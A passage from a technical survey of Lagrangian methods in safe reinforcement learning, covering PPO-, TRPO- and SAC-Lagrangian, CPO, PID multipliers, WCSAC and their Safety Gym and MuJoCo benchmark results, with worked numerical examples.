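and the two weights add up to 1. If neither advantage is ever larger than 3 in size, neither is the combination, whatever λ is. Without the division, the combination could reach 303 at λ = 100, and the gradient would grow in proportion. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, warn that such large changes to the network's weights destabilize learning, and they use the division in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary multiplier. PPO implementations usually train the policy with Adam, which would absorb a gradual change of scale anyway, so the division probably matters most when λ changes suddenly.

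The clipping also applies to the combined advantage. When an action's combined advantage is negative, the actor makes the action less likely, but once its probability has fallen by 20%, lowering it further does not improve the clipped objective. The next batch of data shows whether the change helped.

FSRL, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, clips only the reward term. The cost term keeps lowering the probability of a costly action as long as training on the batch continues, so early stopping is the main limit on this decrease. FSRL stops when its estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies exceeds 0.03, 1.5 times its default target.

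By default, FSRL also rescales the reward advantages and the cost advantages separately within each minibatch, so that each set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 1, a typical difference in cost then has as much influence as a typical difference in reward, even if the original cost differences were a hundred times smaller. This makes it easier to choose settings that work on several tasks. But when the policy has almost stopped incurring cost, the remaining cost differences are mostly noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies it. Two papers that report results for "PPO-Lagrangian" may therefore have run noticeably different algorithms.

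### Two critics instead of one

RCPO's single critic predicted reward minus λ times cost, so each change in λ made its predictions outdated. Stooke and colleagues wanted a multiplier that could change rapidly, and they give this problem as their reason for using two critics.

Separate critics have other practical advantages. OmniSafe lets the user choose one discount factor for reward and another for cost, which is impossible when a single network predicts the sum. A designer can also compare the cost critic's predictions with the costs the agent incurred. With a single critic, an error of 5 in the predicted total could come from the reward or the cost.

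Ray and colleagues trained the two critics as fully separate networks, each with two layers of 256 units. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, both critics shared weights with the policy, which saves computation but allows errors in one critic's predictions to disturb the other's.

### What TRPO-Lagrangian changes

TRPO-Lagrangian keeps steps 1 to 5 and replaces the many clipped steps with one larger step inside a trust region. If g is the gradient of the combined objective and H describes how quickly the divergence grows as the weights change, the step is

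√(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g.

The square root scales the step so that the divergence is about δ. Multiplying g by 101 makes H⁻¹g 101 times larger and the square root 101 times smaller, so the step stays the same. Dividing by 1 + λ therefore makes no difference to TRPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier affects only the direction of the step, so even a very large λ cannot make the policy move further in one iteration.

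TRPO-Lagrangian can't compute H⁻¹g exactly for a large network, so it approximates it, checks the resulting step, and shortens the step if necessary. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), TRPO-Lagrangian shortened the step by 20% at a time, up to ten times. PPO-Lagrangian instead took up to 320 gradient steps on each batch of 2,048 samples.

Unlike CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian doesn't require the new policy's predicted cost to be within the limit, so an update may raise the cost if the gain in reward exceeds the added cost multiplied by λ. If the cost goes over the limit, λ increases, and later updates penalize cost more heavily. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody had proved a worst-case bound on PPO-Lagrangian's violations, not even a loose one like CPO's.

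### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forward or backward. Car has two independently driven wheels, so both turning and driving straight require coordinating them. Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve joints and has to learn to walk before it can do the tasks. Its designers chose its shape so that random actions should keep it upright and move it a little.

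In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked area, and each time it arrives, a new area appears elsewhere. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into a marked area. The agent earns a large reward for completing each goal and small ones for getting closer. Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no constraints and is for debugging, which leaves 18 constrained environments at levels 1 and 2.

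| Task | Unsafe at level 1 | Unsafe at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards | more hazards, and vases |
| Button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | hazards | more hazards, and pillars |

Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, vases are light objects that it can knock aside, and pillars are fixed. Gremlins move quickly, so the robot has to avoid them. A lidar-like sensor reports roughly where each kind of object is.

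Costs from simultaneous unsafe interactions aren't summed, so a robot that touches a gremlin while inside a hazard incurs a cost of only 1 for that step. Hazards don't slow the robot down, so the cost of a hazard measures the time the robot spends inside it. Under the limit of 25 per episode, a robot can cross a few hazards quickly but can't linger in one.

The positions of all these objects change at the start of every episode, so the agent has to learn a general rule for getting past obstacles, and the cost critic has to predict costs for arrangements it has never seen. In the older MuJoCo tasks, an agent could succeed by learning one good sequence of movements.

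### Normalized scores

Returns and costs differ greatly between these environments, so Ray and colleagues divided them by the results of unconstrained PPO in the same environment before averaging. The normalized return is the agent's return divided by PPO's, and the normalized cost rate is the agent's cost rate divided by PPO's. For the constraint, they compared only the excess over the limit:

violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d).

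If unconstrained PPO has a cost return of 125 and the limit is 25, an agent with a cost return of 45 has a violation of 20/100 = 0.2, and one with 15 has a violation of 0. Because the score can't go below zero, a very cautious run doesn't cancel out an unsafe one in the average. The score also doesn't penalize an agent for being far more cautious than necessary, which would show up only in its low return.

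### The 2019 results

Each constrained algorithm was trained three times on each environment, with different random seeds. Runs lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. Each cell below gives the normalized return, violation and cost rate, in that order. Unconstrained PPO scores 1 on all three by definition.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
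| All 18 | 0.24, 0.026, 0.245 | 0.331, 0.018, 0.265 | 0.784, 0.593, 0.646 |
| Level 1 | 0.354, 0.034, 0.299 | 0.509, 0.024, 0.336 | 0.946, 0.757, 0.725 |
| Level 2 | 0.126, 0.019, 0.19 | 0.153, 0.013, 0.195 | 0.621, 0.428, 0.566 |
| Point | 0.348, 0.054, 0.278 | 0.565, 0.014, 0.274 | 1.005, 0.353, 0.514 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004, 0.238 | 0.374, 0.022, 0.244 | 0.794, 0.361, 0.545 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021, 0.218 | 0.054, 0.019, 0.277 | 0.552, 1.065, 0.878 |

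Both Lagrangian algorithms removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost, and CPO removed about 40%. The Lagrangian algorithms therefore rank higher under the rule that every infeasible policy ranks below every feasible one. A designer who treats the limit as a guideline might prefer CPO, because it kept more than three quarters of PPO's return, while the Lagrangian algorithms kept a quarter to a third. On Doggo, however, CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than that of an agent that ignored cost.

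Neither Lagrangian algorithm is clearly better. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward but also had a higher cost rate. Part of its lead in reward may be unrelated to constraints, since unconstrained TRPO scored 1.094 across the 18 environments and 1.436 on Point.

From level 1 to level 2, return relative to PPO in the same environments fell by 64% for PPO-Lagrangian and by 70% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Unlike an unconstrained agent, which can ignore the extra obstacles, a constrained agent has to find a way around them, and in a dense enough arena it may learn that staying put is safer.

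On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents met the limit by making almost no progress on their tasks. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and reach goals, and constrained agents did reasonably well with robots that were easy to control. Agents failed only when they had to satisfy the constraint while learning to control a difficult robot. One plausible reason is that a robot learning to walk stumbles into hazards before it earns much reward, so λ rises and the agent learns to avoid moving. Tessler and colleagues had warned of the same problem with large fixed penalties. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe walking would need further research.

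The choice of environments also affects these algorithms' scores. To save computation, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments, where TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565, compared with 0.331 on all 18. Four of the six use Point, and only one is at level 2, so results on the two sets aren't comparable.

### Why CPO lost its lead

These results reversed the 2017 ranking, in which CPO kept the cost closer to the limit than an algorithm much like TRPO-Lagrangian did. In *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the suite, OpenAI said this overturned a previous result in the field.

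Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error: the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate calculation of H⁻¹g. TRPO-Lagrangian has all three, but it uses these approximations only to choose a step, whereas CPO also uses them to set the weight on the cost.

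Suppose a policy's cost is 35, against a limit of 25. CPO picks a step that should remove the excess according to its linear model, but the real cost doesn't change. At the next update, CPO picks a similar step, because nothing in the algorithm strengthens the correction after a failure. A learned multiplier, by contrast, rises by 10η at every iteration until the measured cost comes down. It needs only a measurement of the cost and a step direction that lowers it on average, not a correct prediction of how the cost will respond. This difference would explain the result, but Ray and colleagues ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

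The Safety Gym experiments also omitted the network that had predicted unsafe states for CPO in 2017. That network added a safety margin, and its output rose gradually where the true cost jumps from 0 to 1. CPO's linear model of the cost should be more accurate when the signal is gradual, so omitting the network may have hurt CPO more than the algorithms it was compared with.

Three seeds is a small sample, and the published averages don't include the spread between runs. Chance is still unlikely to explain CPO's higher violation, because the averages cover 54 runs per algorithm and CPO's violation was at least six times that of either Lagrangian algorithm on every robot. The smaller gap between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian is much less certain, and so is any ranking within a single environment.

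Tuning is a bigger concern, because Ray and colleagues adjusted the settings of each type of algorithm by hand and caution that the results don't show the best that each can do. A different trust region or a stricter internal limit might have brought CPO's cost down. The Lagrangian methods met the limit more easily with these settings, but this doesn't show that CPO can't meet it.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues ran the same three constrained algorithms on six MuJoCo robots, with ten seeds. The cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the cost as a percentage of the limit.

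| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1291, 96% | 1586, 105% | 1406, 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 1141, 100% | 1622, 109% | 1471, 99% |
| Hopper | 1434, 98% | 750, 106% | 1167, 97% |
| Humanoid | 471, 94% | 4062, 95% | 3953, 79% |
| Swimmer | 29.7, 101% | 21.2, 117% | 20.3, 97% |
| Walker2d | 2074, 100% | 1153, 99% | 1040, 95% |

Here CPO was the only algorithm to meet the limit on all six robots, and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by at most about 1%, but its reward on Humanoid was an eighth of CPO's. Speed, like torque, is a smooth cost that the agent incurs at every step, so CPO's approximations should be more accurate here than on Safety Gym. The results are therefore compatible with Ray and colleagues' explanation.

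Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Circle task from 2017 with an ant and a humanoid. All the algorithms ended close to the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian earned over 50% more reward than CPO on both robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned nearly the same reward. These are final scores, so they don't contradict the 2017 finding that the cost can get out of control partway through training when the multiplier adapts slowly.

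The comparison has its own bias because its purpose was to introduce a new algorithm, FOCOPS, which earned the highest reward on all but one of these eight tasks. The researchers also capped the multiplier at 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and at 2 for TRPO-Lagrangian. A cap can keep the multiplier below the value needed to enforce the constraint, but they tried several caps, as well as no cap, and found that the choice made little difference. FOCOPS learns its own multiplier with the usual dual update, so its success is not evidence against learned multipliers.

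### The PID multiplier

An agent can meet the cost limit at the end of training but exceed it earlier. Stooke and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym and saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most environments. They used ideas from control engineering to trace the problem to the dual update, which adjusts λ to hold the cost at the limit, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating to hold a temperature.

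The dual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. This prevents the multiplier λ from settling while any violation remains, but it also makes λ respond late. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just when the cost has come back down to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls for too long, and the cycle begins again.

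PID control adds a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. At each iteration, the algorithm computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

The three constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, λ follows the ordinary dual update. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it does not discourage the agent from becoming safer.

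Suppose the cost limit is 25, the accumulated sum I is 100, and the proportional, integral and derivative constants are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01. If the cost rises from 35 to 45, then Δ = 20, I = 120 and D = 10, so λ = 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.42. If the cost then falls back to 35, Δ = 10, I = 130 and D = 0, so λ = 0.1 + 0.13 = 0.23. λ responds strongly to the jump and drops as soon as the cost falls. The integral term alone would have given a weaker response of 0.12, which would have grown to 0.13 even as the cost fell.

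Stooke and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which the weights x and the multiplier change continuously. If the constraint is g(x) = 0, the ordinary method moves the weights according to

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the system back toward the constraint, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the system swings back and forth. The proportional term replaces A with A + β∇g∇gᵀ, where β is its strength. The added part can never be negative, so it can only add friction. The model says nothing about noisy estimates or clipped updates, so whether it describes deep networks is a question for experiments.

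The experiments used PPO and a network with memory in four Safety Gym environments covering all three robots, with four runs per setting. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess over the limit during training in all four environments, over a wide range of K_I. On the harder of the two Doggo Goal tasks, most oscillations disappeared for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. K_I could therefore be off by a factor of several hundred and still give a good result.

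A large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered reward. The multiplier swung between extremes, so in some iterations the agent learned almost nothing about reward. The derivative term prevented the overshoot that remained with the proportional and integral terms, and it made the cost approach the limit more slowly, which could give a supervisor time to step in.

Stooke and colleagues called these results a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 results because the network was different and the cost limits for Doggo were 50 and 200 instead of 25. The PID version clearly beat the ordinary multiplier in the same code, which is a fairer comparison. Stooke and colleagues set the constants by hand and had to smooth a noisy cost estimate before they could use the new terms. The older convergence proofs also don't cover the fast-moving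 multiplier.

### Balancing the reward and cost gradients

The right λ also depends on arbitrary units. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy is unchanged, but the right λ becomes ten times larger. All three PID constants would have to grow tenfold to produce the same training run. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during a run, as the agent learns to earn more reward.

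Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ) as before, the policy follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

Here β is the ratio of the two gradient lengths, not the damping strength in the spring equation. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal influence on the step, whatever their units. The researchers tested this by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves differed dramatically without the β rescaling, but with it they were nearly identical on the simplest Point task and roughly the same on a harder Doggo task. One possible weakness is that when the agent rarely incurs any cost, ∇J_C is short and mostly noise, and β magnifies that noise.

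The PID multiplier has since become the default in FSRL's PPO-Lagrangian, while OmniSafe's version keeps the ordinary dual update. Researchers proposing new algorithms still criticize the ordinary update. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), for example, object that it corrects violations only after they happen and may oscillate and overshoot. Achiam and colleagues made a similar objection in 2017. Later studies have compared the two multipliers on more tasks, with less one-sided results.

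## 2019 to 2022: Lagrangian versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC

PPO-Lagrangian's Safety Gym runs took 10 million steps on the simpler robots and 100 million on Doggo. In a simulator, extra steps only take computing time, but on a real machine each one risks a collision. An agent that holds its cost rate at 0.025 still accumulates 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training, compared with 25,000 if it could learn the task in a million. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines sample efficiency in constrained problems by both the number of steps and the total cost accumulated in reaching a given reward.

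Off-policy algorithms can need fewer environment steps because they train on each stored step many times. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) tested a Lagrangian version of DDPG, and Lagrangian versions of SAC and TD3 followed. The additions are as short as they are for PPO, but these algorithms lack PPO's clipping and its fresh batches of complete episodes.

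### SAC-Lagrangian step by step

Sehoon Ha and colleagues introduced SAC-Lagrangian in 2020 to teach a real robot to walk, with a limit on the cost at each step. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe the version for a limit on the total cost. It maximizes reward under two constraints: the cost return must be at most d, and the policy's entropy must be at least a chosen minimum. One round goes as follows:

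1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each step in the replay buffer as (s, a, r, c, s′), where s′ is the next state. It keeps the reward and the cost separate.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps. For each next state s′, it samples a new action a′ from the current policy.
3. Two reward critics move toward r + γ[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − β log π(a′|s′)]. The last term is the entropy bonus, and β is its weight.
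4. One cost critic moves toward c + γQ_C(s′, a′), with no entropy bonus and no minimum.
5. The actor changes to reduce the batch average of β log π(a|s) − Q_R(s, a) + λQ_C(s, a). Here a is a new action from the current policy, and Q_R is the smaller of the two reward predictions.
6. The weight β rises if the policy's entropy is below the minimum and falls if it is above.
7. The dual update is λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q_C(s, a) − d)).
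8. Slowly changing copies of the critics, which supply the predictions in steps 3 and 4, move slightly toward the current critics.

The new action in step 2 makes old data usable. The stored reward, cost and next state describe the environment, which hasn't changed, and a′ comes from the current policy. The critics can therefore use steps taken by earlier policies to estimate the current policy's future reward and cost. These estimates are less reliable for actions unlike any in the buffer.

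In step 7, d has to be on the same discounted scale as the cost critic. For episodes of T steps, Liu and colleagues multiply the episode limit by

(1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)).

With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.1, so a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to incur cost at every step, which is false for a robot that starts beside a hazard and then has a clear path to its goal.

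### Two multipliers at once

For fixed critics, the policy that minimizes the actor's loss chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp((Q_R − λQ_C) / β).

The multiplier λ determines how the actions rank, and β determines how strongly the policy favors the top-ranked ones, so both affect the cost.

In the earlier example, the fast and careful options have rewards of 20 and 12, and their costs of 60 and 10 become 6 and 1 on the critic's scale, where the limit is 2.5. At λ = 2, the combined values are 20 − 12 = 8 for fast and 12 − 2 = 10 for careful. If β = 1, the policy chooses fast about 12% of the time and the average cost is 1.6, so the dual update lowers λ. If β = 3, with the same task and critics, the policy chooses fast about 34% of the time and the average cost is 2.7, so the dual update raises λ.

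The two updates can also work against each other. Raising λ to 4 widens the gap between the two combined values from 2 to 12, which makes the policy almost deterministic. Its entropy may then fall below the minimum, so β rises, the policy becomes more random, and the cost goes up again. Yang and colleagues recommend a low entropy minimum for safety-critical tasks, or none, because a nearly deterministic policy is less risky once the agent has finished exploring.

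### What DDPG-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian change

DDPG-Lagrangian has no entropy term, so λ is its only multiplier. Its actor shifts its action μ(s) in the direction that increases

Q_R(s, μ(s)) − λQ_C(s, μ(s)).

The actor therefore depends on the slope of the cost critic, which is how much the predicted cost changes when the motor commands change slightly. PPO's actor needs only an estimate of the cost of the actions in its batch. Slopes are harder to learn when the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. SAC-Lagrangian also depends on them, and Liu and colleagues suspect that training one policy with gradients from several critics can be unstable.

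TD3-Lagrangian keeps this actor and adds TD3's two reward critics, delayed actor updates and noise on target actions. The cost critic has to be handled separately, because TD3's minimum of two predictions is unsuitable for cost. Liu and colleagues train the cost critic with the plain target from step 4 above in their DDPG, TD3 and SAC versions. Later algorithms often train several cost critics. If two of them predict 3 and 5, the average of 4 is a neutral choice and the maximum of 5 is a cautious one. CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian, 2024), for example, deliberately uses a high estimate.

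SAC's actor can learn to randomize, as the best policy does in the two-policy example. DDPG's and TD3's actors choose a single action in each state, so they may have to switch back and forth between actions as λ changes.

### Where the multiplier gets its signal

The dual update needs an estimate of the policy's cost, which off-policy algorithms either measure directly or predict with the cost critic. Chow and colleagues average the cost over complete runs of the current policy, much as OmniSafe does in PPO-Lagrangian. Step 7 of SAC-Lagrangian instead uses the critic's predictions for states from the replay buffer. Liu and colleagues compute the multipliers of their baselines from the converted limit, which implies that they also use the critic.

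The critic's estimate is available at every gradient step, whereas an episode's total cost is known only when the episode ends. An off-policy agent can update its policy after every step, so the total cost of a 1,000-step episode may reflect up to 1,000 slightly different policies.

But the replayed states are a biased sample, because many come from older policies. If the agent spent its early training among hazards, the buffer contains many states near hazards. The predicted cost from those states may stay high long after the agent has learned to avoid them, which keeps λ too high.

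Errors in the critic can push λ the other way. Suppose a policy costs 40 per episode against a limit of 25, or 4 against 2.5 on the critic's scale. If the critic predicts half the true cost, its estimate is 2, and λ falls at every update although the policy is 60% over the limit. If λ were updated from measured costs instead, it would rise. The halved predictions would then do little harm, because predicted cost affects the actor only through the product λQ_C, and λ could settle at twice its usual value to compensate. But no single λ can correct an error that differs between actions, even with measured costs.

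*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) objects that WCSAC updates λ from the critic's risk estimate. If the critic underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent violates the constraint. Such underestimation is likely in off-policy learning because the actor favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The newer algorithm instead updates λ from the measured costs of the worst episodes.

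### DDPG and PPO on the same tasks

Chow and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of DDPG and PPO with a rival method that converts the episode limit into a limit on each action. A new action may raise the predicted future cost by at most (1 − γ)(d − J_C) compared with the current policy's action. With γ = 0.99 and 10 units of the limit unused, this allowance is 0.1. If the actor's output exceeds the allowance, a final network layer moves the action just far enough to satisfy a linear approximation of the condition. Another variant applies the condition to the policy's weights.

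The four simulated tasks had these limits:

| Task | What incurs cost | Episode length | Limit for DDPG | Limit for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | each step outside a strip | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | each bomb collected | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 | 5 |

Each experiment used 10 seeds, and a grid search chose the settings for every algorithm, including the initial λ, so the baselines were tuned more carefully than they often are.

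The DDPG algorithms tended to learn faster on every task except Point-Circle, and the PPO algorithms controlled the cost better. Chow and colleagues suggest that reusing old data explains both results. It gives DDPG more to learn from, but the stored states differ from those the current policy visits, which makes tight control of the cost harder. Both findings cover each family as a whole, including the versions that use the rival method.

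On two of the three tasks where DDPG learned faster, its cost limit was twice PPO's, which makes reward easier to earn and weakens the evidence that DDPG is faster. Ant-Gather episodes also start with only 8 bombs, so unless bombs reappear, an agent could not exceed a limit of 10. Of the three tasks, only HalfCheetah-Safe had equal limits. This problem does not affect the finding on cost control, because PPO met the same limits or stricter ones.

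On HalfCheetah-Safe and both Gather tasks, DDPG-Lagrangian ended with a clearly lower return than at least one version of the rival method. PPO-Lagrangian violated the limit during training on these tasks, even though PPO generally controlled cost better. On Point-Circle, DDPG-Lagrangian earned much more reward than the rival versions but violated the limit more often, while PPO-Lagrangian roughly matched them on both measures.

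Another experiment trained DDPG versions to drive a simulated robot through an office building, with a limit of 100 on the total energy of its collisions. The Lagrangian agent tended to zigzag, collided more, and generally reached its goal less often than the rivals, but every algorithm ended above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit being too strict. The only policy they ran on a real robot was trained with the rival method.

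### WCSAC and the worst episodes

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in most episodes. Yang and colleagues give a two-step example with a cost limit of 1.95, where moving at either step earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

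Their algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues had used the same measure in 2015, but WCSAC builds it into SAC-Lagrangian. One network predicts the mean future cost Q_C and another predicts its variance V_C. Assuming that the cost follows a normal distribution, the average over the worst fraction α is

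Γ = Q_C + (φ(z)/α)√V_C,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point with a fraction α of the distribution below it. WCSAC then uses Γ in place of Q_C in both the actor's loss and the dual update. The number of standard deviations it adds to the mean is about 0.2 for α = 0.9, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1.

The main test was a simple Safety Gym task in which a Point robot drives to a goal among hazards in fixed positions. The limit was 15, and each agent trained for 3 million steps with three seeds. Yang and colleagues then ran each agent's final policies for 300 episodes.

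| Agent | Average return | Average cost | Average cost, worst 50% | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian satisfied its constraint, with an average cost just under 15, but the worst 30 of the 300 episodes accounted for nearly all of that cost. Those 30 episodes also had far higher costs than the unconstrained agent's worst episodes. Yang and colleagues saw agents get stuck in hazards before reaching the goal early in training, and the final policy may still have done so from a few starting positions.

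WCSAC with α = 0.1 brought the worst 10% down to 14.3, as intended, but had the lowest return of the trained agents. The other two WCSAC agents were much more cautious than necessary. With α = 0.5, the agent had to keep the average of its worst half below 15, and that average ended at 3.6. A well-adjusted multiplier would have let the agent use more of the limit.

WCSAC with α = 0.9 also beat SAC-Lagrangian on return and cost, although its constraint was only slightly stricter. One bad SAC-Lagrangian run out of three could account for much of the difference. The task was fairly mild, since even the unconstrained agent exceeded the limit by only 6.7.

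The normal distribution poorly fits costs that are usually zero and occasionally huge. Suppose that 10% of episodes cost 141.8 and the rest cost 0.13, roughly as for SAC-Lagrangian. The mean is 14.3 and the standard deviation is about 42.5, so the formula gives an average of about 89 for the worst 10%, more than a third below the true value of 141.8. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore also tried quantile regression, which learns the cost levels that divide the distribution into parts. They found that it led to more conservative behavior and controlled risk well in complex environments.

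### Off-policy baselines with PID multipliers

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with ten seeds on five tasks. One task, Car-Circle, is the 2017 Circle task with a car. In the two Goal tasks, Point and Car robots press a sequence of buttons among fixed obstacles, and the two Button tasks add moving obstacles. The off-policy baselines were Lagrangian versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG. All three used the PID multiplier, which Liu and colleagues chose over the ordinary dual update to make the baselines stronger. The on-policy baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

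Over the last 20% of training, the on-policy baselines met the cost limit better than the off-policy ones. This agrees with Chow and colleagues' finding on DDPG and PPO, and suggests that the PID multiplier doesn't remove the off-policy algorithms' disadvantage. But the on-policy algorithms needed far more steps to reach this result, and PPO-Lagrangian had low rewards and varied widely from run to run.

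The new algorithm in the comparison, constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), is also off-policy. For each batch of stored states, it samples actions from the current policy and reweights them by

exp((Q_R − λQ_C) / η),

where η controls how far the reweighted policy can be from the current one. CVPO solves for λ and η from scratch on each batch, so it has a multiplier but no dual update. It then trains the actor to imitate the reweighted actions, with a cap on how far the policy can move.

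CVPO kept its reward high and met the cost limit better than the off-policy baselines, which were Lagrangian versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG. It reached the same reward as the on-policy baselines with 100 to 1,000 times less total cost, so using off-policy data can greatly reduce total cost.

CVPO trained its cost critic by the same rule as those three baselines, with networks of the same size, so that rule can't fully explain the baselines' violations. The cap on policy changes seems to matter, because without it CVPO exceeded the cost limit on Car-Button and earned less reward on Car-Circle and Point-Goal. None of the three base algorithms has such a cap. Liu and colleagues didn't add one to SAC-Lagrangian, which would have been the most direct test.

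The tasks may also have favored off-policy learning. Liu and colleagues used the same layout of buttons and obstacles in every episode and shortened the episodes to speed up training. Their results are therefore not comparable with the 2019 Safety Gym results, where agents faced a new layout in each episode.

### Newer off-policy actors

Later work has mostly changed the actor or how it explores. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses WCSAC's tendency to explore too little. It adds a second policy that gathers data by shifting the usual actions toward ones with a higher optimistic estimate of reward. An optimistic estimate of the worst-case cost determines whether the shift also favors higher or lower cost.

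*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces SAC's actor with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. SAC's actor draws actions from a bell curve, which has only one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, that peak may fall between the two routes, while a diffusion model can represent both.

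A diffusion actor alone didn't solve the problem. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the multiplier oscillated and the agent repeatedly violated the limit. The algorithm, augmented Lagrangian-guided diffusion (ALGD), therefore changes the penalty on an action from λ(Q_C − d) to

(max(0, λ + ρ(Q_C − d))² − λ²) / (2ρ).

The penalty for each additional unit of predicted cost is then max(0, λ + ρ(Q_C − d)). With λ = 0.5, ρ = 1 and a limit d of 2.5, the penalty per unit is 2.5 instead of 0.5 for an action with a predicted cost of 4.5, and zero for an action with a predicted cost of 1. The ρ term acts like the proportional term of the PID multiplier, but it applies to each action separately and penalizes dangerous actions even before λ rises.

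Cheng and colleagues state that the change leaves the optimal policy the same once λ reaches its correct value. In general, this is true only where the two penalties agree. In the example, the total penalty on the costlier action is 3 instead of 1, so a policy that chooses actions by their penalized value would choose it less often. In practice, ALGD may therefore enforce something stricter than a limit on the average.

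On Safety Gym tasks and speed-limited MuJoCo robots, ALGD met the limit on every task with competitive rewards. Several Lagrangian baselines earned relatively high rewards on the PointButton tasks and HalfCheetah but far exceeded the limit. Adding the new penalty to SAC without the diffusion actor did not consistently improve results, so the gains seem to depend on combining the two. ALGD still updates λ from its cost critics on replayed data, and it averages several critics to reduce the error.

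The older algorithms remain in use as baselines. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian to control tasks in which a system must reach a target region and stay there. It assigns a cost of 1 to each failure, so the cost limit becomes a limit on the probability of failing.

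## 2019 to 2026: legged and other real robots

Roboticists have used cost limits for two purposes. The first is to protect a real robot while it learns, since it can burn out a motor or break a leg in a fall. This requires low costs throughout training. The second is to train a policy in simulation that the hardware can carry out. Accidents during training then do no harm, but the final policy has to stay within the cost limits on a real robot that differs from the simulated one.

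### Penalty weights and physical limits

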